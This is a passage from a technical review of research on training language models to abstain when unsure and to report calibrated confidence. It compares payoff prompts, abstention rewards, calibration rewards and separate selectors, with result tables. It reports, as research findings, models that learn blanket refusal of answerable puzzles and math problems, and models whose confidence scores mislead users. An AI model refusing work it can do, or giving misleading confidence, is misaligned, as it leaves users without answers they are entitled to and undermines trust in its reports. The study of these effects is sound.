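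Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at declining such questions. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training emphasizes. Kalai and colleagues' argument may explain this. Reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer, and if every practice problem has one, saying that a problem can't be solved never earns a reward.

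Newer results suggest that this tendency is not inevitable. The two Gemini 4 models with hallucination rates of 4% ran at medium and high reasoning settings, and Astra's rate of 51% was at its maximum setting. For Claude Fable 5.2, raising the setting from high to maximum increased accuracy from 77% to 79%, while the implied number of wrong answers stayed at about 12 or 13 per hundred. However, these figures come from questions about obscure facts, and a model that declines to answer those may still accept a false premise. They also compare different amounts of reasoning in a finished model, whereas *AbstentionBench* examined the effect of training.

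The agents that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 often went ahead with flawed requests, though the tests do not show whether reasoning training caused this.

### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written prompt could make models abstain more often, without fully solving the problem. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, examined how much a prompt can achieve if it states the payoffs. Their prompt asks for a confidence rating with each answer, announces the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering is worthwhile if

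p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

so the implied threshold is 0.7.

The model first answered or declined. If it declined, a second prompt made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one. Zong and colleagues summarize the results by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers given, then subtracting 1. A score of 1 means the model withheld all its wrong answers and no right answers, and 0 means its refusals were unrelated to whether it was right.

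The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. The last column shows how all four methods score under the announced points, although only the I-CALM prompt mentioned those points.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Errors withheld | Right answers given | Summary | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
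| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Threshold on verbal confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The I-CALM prompt did much better than the plain question, but a separate threshold on the model's verbal confidence, set to give the same coverage, did slightly better still. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, did better with I-CALM than with the threshold. Averaged over all three models, I-CALM's summary figure was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative with the same coverage. Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty had unpredictable effects, with Llama answering only 0.2% of the questions and Gemini answering 70%.

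Zong and colleagues also varied the parts of the prompt. The points offered for declining to answer affected the models' behaviour most. Asking the models for their confidence kept them from declining too indiscriminately, and including the principles further concentrated their refusals on questions they were likely to get wrong.

Announcing payoffs is therefore an easy way to make a model more selective, but it did not make GPT-5 mini follow the threshold that the payoffs implied. If the model had answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right, more than 70% of its answers would have been right on average, but only 64.5% were. It earned 0.34 points per question under the announced rules, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering.

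## Training a model to follow a stated confidence target

Older models responded even less than GPT-5 mini to points announced in a prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, earn 0 for "I don't know" and lose up to 100 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models ever declined, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. The penalty had some effect on harder science questions, where GPT-4o declined 21% at the highest penalty and 5% with no penalty.

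Developers can instead apply the points during training, so that the model learns when declining pays.

### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each practice question, and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". Several methods from 2025 use three rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. By the cost formula, the model then gets the highest average reward by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ).

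*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets λ to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. It uses a common training algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", and both earn the same reward, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With three rewards, "I don't know" earns more than the wrong answer, so it is above average and becomes more likely.

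They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions that came with search results. They also varied the reward for declining, which changes the implied threshold. For the first trained version in the table, they scored declining as a wrong answer.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
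| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined to answer more often as the implied threshold rose. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for declining because it gives the highest score when they subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. But that score implies a threshold of 0.5. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the version with a reward of 0.5 would score higher.

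Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The next table shows their results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult math problems.

| Penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
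| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

All the models were right more often than their thresholds required, but only the highest penalty made this a real test, because the model trained without a penalty was already right 88.6% of the time. Training a model for the exact penalty used in scoring did not always give the best score. By the figures in the table, the model trained with a penalty of 1 would earn the most points at penalties of 1, 2 and 5.

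A company that needed many thresholds would still have to train and store several models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model with the penalty stated in its prompt. The share of problems this model declined changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

### Why an honest rating earns the most

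Another way to serve many thresholds is to have the model state its confidence and let a separate program decide whether to show the answer. The training must then reward honest ratings. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

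y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The model loses points whenever its rating q is above or below p, so an honest rating is best. An honest rating earns p² on average, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to give a worse answer just because it can rate that answer more accurately.

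Some scoring rules that reward honest ratings lack this second property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, instead of the squared error. A model with an even chance of being right that honestly rated its confidence at 50% would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and rating it at 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that wrong answer also earns 0, but the honest attempt averages 0.25.

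Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about supplied passages. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the two were about equally accurate (62.1% and 63.0%). Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with the ordinary model's 0.50. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the ordinary model's 0.46 but too high for an operator to treat its confidence ratings as probabilities.

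In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward from a confidence threshold. They considered a program that shows an answer only if its stated confidence reaches the user's threshold, and averaged the model's rewards over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is exactly the RLCR formula, so training a model to rate its confidence honestly amounts to training it for every threshold at once.

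Researchers trained a small Qwen model on math alone. On 100 very hard math problems, its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.72 before training. GPT-5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, although it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 40%. A model can therefore be good at judging its answers without being especially good at the task. On factual questions, which the training had not covered, the small model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Its ratings on these questions were still far too high, since it answered only 6% of them correctly.

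### How the training algorithm erased the target

Before turning to ratings, Wu and colleagues tried putting a confidence target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. They drew a random target t for each practice question and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). The trained model declined to answer about equally often whatever the target was, and it declined even when the target was 0 and a wrong answer carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues suspected that training on so many targets at once was too noisy.

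*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to one step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, GRPO divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. For example, a group of eight answers might contain six wrong ones and two that say "I don't know".

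| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Average reward of the group | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| "I don't know", minus the average | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Wrong answer, minus the average | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| "I don't know", after division | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Wrong answer, after division | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the standard deviation is nine times as large too. After the division, the model gets exactly the same push toward declining at both targets. The same thing happens in any group with two different rewards. If a share ρ of the answers earns the higher reward, those answers end up with

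√((1 − ρ) / ρ)

and the rest with −√(ρ / (1 − ρ)). Neither expression contains the penalty. A group in which all the answers earn the same reward gives no push at all. Only groups with right, wrong and declined answers retain some information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that these were rare and became rarer as training went on.

Three changes produced a method called RLEC. The first was to drop the division but still subtract the average. In the example, "I don't know" then gets 0.75 at a target of 0.5 and 6.75 at a target of 0.9.

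Without the division, though, very large penalties can dominate the training. The penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at a target of 0.99, so a few questions with high targets could outweigh all the others. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards for a target p by

(1 − p)ᵇ,

where b controls how strongly they shrink the rewards at high targets. If the model has probability q of being right, answering then earns on average

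(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − p).

This is positive exactly when q is above p, so the threshold stays the same for every value of b.

The choice of b still affects how well the model learns. With b at 1, a right answer scores 1 − p and a wrong one scores −p. The difference is always 1, so a group that contains only right and wrong answers again carries no information about the target. A model trained with b fixed at 1 failed to distinguish between targets. With b fixed at 0, the model did distinguish between them, but the share of questions it declined swung sharply during training. The third change therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and more stability later.

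The best evidence for this explanation is that with the division put back into RLEC, the model declined almost equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But the division can't be the only cause of such failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues also trained without it, and their single model still responded weakly to the stated penalty. Shorter training may explain the difference. Their model trained for at most 150 steps, compared with about 590 for RLEC, where behavior at the highest target separated from behavior at the other targets only around the middle of training.

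### Where the trained model misses its target

He and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 15,000 math problems and 15,000 questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. They prompted the model to answer only if it was at least p confident and otherwise to write "I am not sure". The user sets the threshold, and the model answers or abstains without showing a score.

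As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It clearly responded to the target, unlike the models trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty or the method of Wu and colleagues, but at the highest target its accuracy was still nine percentage points too low.

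The shortfall varied greatly between the eight benchmarks. For each one, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the target, counting the shortfall as 0 when the model met the target, and averaged this over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. A model that was always wrong would have an average shortfall of 0.45.

| Benchmark | Subject | Right when forced to answer, 4B | Shortfall, 4B | Shortfall, 30B |
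|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School math | 92% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MATH-500 | Competition math | 71% | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| AIME | Hard competition math | 20% | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA | Supplied passages | 68% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science | 67% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 36% | 0.157 | 0.072 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | 14% | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Factual recall | 5% | 0.381 | 0.368 |

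The two factual recall tests account for 70% of the smaller model's total shortfall and 87% of the larger one's. A model would have a shortfall of 0.381 if about 8% of its answers were right at every target, even when the user asked for 90%.

Difficulty alone does not explain this, since AIME was almost as hard for the smaller model as AA-Omniscience, but the model's shortfall on AIME was only 0.090. Even that figure may overstate the problem, because the measure counts a model's accuracy as 0 if it answers nothing at some target. Declining every question at a target of 0.9 would produce exactly 0.090. The models seem better at recognizing when a calculation has failed than when a memory is false.

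The same convention affects the comparison with RLCR. He and colleagues also trained RLCR models and used a separate program to apply the threshold. Over all questions, the smaller RLCR model had a shortfall of 0.090, compared with 0.013 for RLEC, but RLCR's figure again matches that of a model that never reached 90% confidence. A fairer comparison adds 1 − p for each right answer and subtracts p for each wrong one. On that score, RLCR did better at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). He and colleagues trained each version only once, so neither lead is reliable.

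RLEC does allow finer control than RLCR. On AIME problems, the share of questions the model declined rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, and the trend continued to 0.95, which is higher than any target used in training. RLCR's confidence scores came only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold between two adjacent steps had no effect.

### Training a separate selector

An operator can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Their selector, a lightly retrained copy of the model, read a question and a proposed answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They trained it on 8,000 of the original model's answers, calibrated it on 500 other questions, and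 showed an answer only if its estimated probability exceeded the target.

They also trained the answering model with reinforcement learning in four slightly different ways. Their baseline was the untrained model's P(True), the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being true, after calibration. The table shows the best of the four trained models, with coverage and points averaged over targets of 0.65 and 0.85. Points are counted as in the last comparison, and always declining earns 0.

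| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong among answered | Points | NQ-Open coverage | Wrong among answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Trained answering model | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered one and a half times as many questions as P(True) and made fewer errors. At a target of 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for P(True). At a target of 0.85, P(True) answered only two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% with an error rate of 11.3%, within the 15% that the target allows.

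The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. With its calibration from TriviaQA and a target of 0.85, 33.8% of its answers were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a program that never answers. Strict grading may explain part of the poor result, because answers had to match a listed wording. After Terven and colleagues hand-corrected the grades for a sample of answers, the selector scored −0.004, too close to 0 to tell whether it was better or worse than never answering.

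Terven and colleagues trained at a much smaller scale than He and colleagues. Each of their reinforcement learning runs used 504 questions and 12,096 sampled answers of at most 32 tokens, and took about two hours on one small machine. RLEC went through 30,000 questions five times, sampling eight answers per question each time. That produced 1.2 million answers, about a hundred times as many, of up to 4,096 tokens each. The selector used about four times as many questions as the reinforcement learning runs, but took only 38 minutes to train per run, plus less than two hours to prepare answers that all the runs shared.

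Terven and colleagues also used the reward with b at 1, which RLEC reaches only at the end of its schedule. They acknowledged that if every sampled response is an answer, changing the target has no effect on the training signal. Raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points. Coverage also fell by about 2 points in a version whose reward ignored the target, and results varied widely between repeated runs.

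The comparison is therefore good evidence that a selector works better than reinforcement learning when training is limited to a few hours. It doesn't show much about large-scale reinforcement learning, because the budget and the reward both made reinforcement learning unlikely to succeed here. None of these studies compared a selector with RLEC on the same model and budget. A selector adds a scoring step to every answer, while a model trained with RLEC makes the decision as it responds.

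### Blanket refusal

Training that penalizes mistakes can teach a model to decline nearly everything. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle. Declining was better than answering every puzzle and getting 84% right, which would average about −2.4 points. Answering selectively would have been better still, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 did this and would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the penalty of 20. Once a model declines every time, all the answers in a group receive the same reward, so training gives it no signal to start answering again.

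The model trained with a penalty of 10 almost failed in the same way. A quarter of the way through training, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, and stopping then would have produced a nearly useless model. It later recovered and declined only about 10% of them.

Training by imitation can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues trained one model to copy the reply "I don't know" for factual questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, and to copy the right answer for the others. On school math problems, which were not in the training, this model declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Before the training, it had got 83.0% right. A model trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions declined only 2.7% of the math problems and got 84.6% right.

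### Lost ability

A model that gives fewer right answers may have lost some ability, or it may be withholding answers it could still give. Making it answer every question distinguishes the two. When He and colleagues did this by setting the target to 0, the smaller RLEC model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. The larger RLEC model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. RLEC therefore reduced the models' ability little, if at all.

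Training a model to imitate written discussions of uncertainty may make it less accurate on other subjects. Damani and colleagues had one model imitate 500 such examples before reinforcement learning on math problems. This gave their best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. They suggest that the imitation made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

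### Scores that stop tracking the truth

A confidence score may also become less reliable when training rewards it. RLCR checks each score against the right answer, so a model can't raise its reward on the training questions just by reporting high confidence, but training doesn't check its scores on other subjects. Damani and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, especially on unfamiliar material.

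Wu and colleagues found a larger failure in the score from a critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. On very hard math problems, the critic had a calibration error of 0.06, the lowest of all the scores they tested. On factual questions, the error was 0.67. The critic still ranked those answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73, but a threshold that worked for math would have let through many false answers.

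A model can also earn a high reward with confidence ratings that are individually wrong. Wu and colleagues had a model rate every step of a solution and based the reward on the product of the ratings. If a ten-step solution is wrong and the model rates each step at 80%, the product is 11%, which is appropriately low, but a user reading the steps would see only high ratings. Basing the reward on the lowest rating instead encouraged the model to single out the weakest step and reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.31 to 0.26.

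A model trained to score confidence can only learn to predict what the grader measures. In the sample that Terven and colleagues checked by hand, 40 of the 62 answers that strict matching had marked wrong were right. They did not draw the sample purely at random, so these counts do not show how often the matching was wrong on the full tests. The same kind of matching also supplied the selector's training labels, so the selector was partly learning to predict whether an answer used the expected wording.
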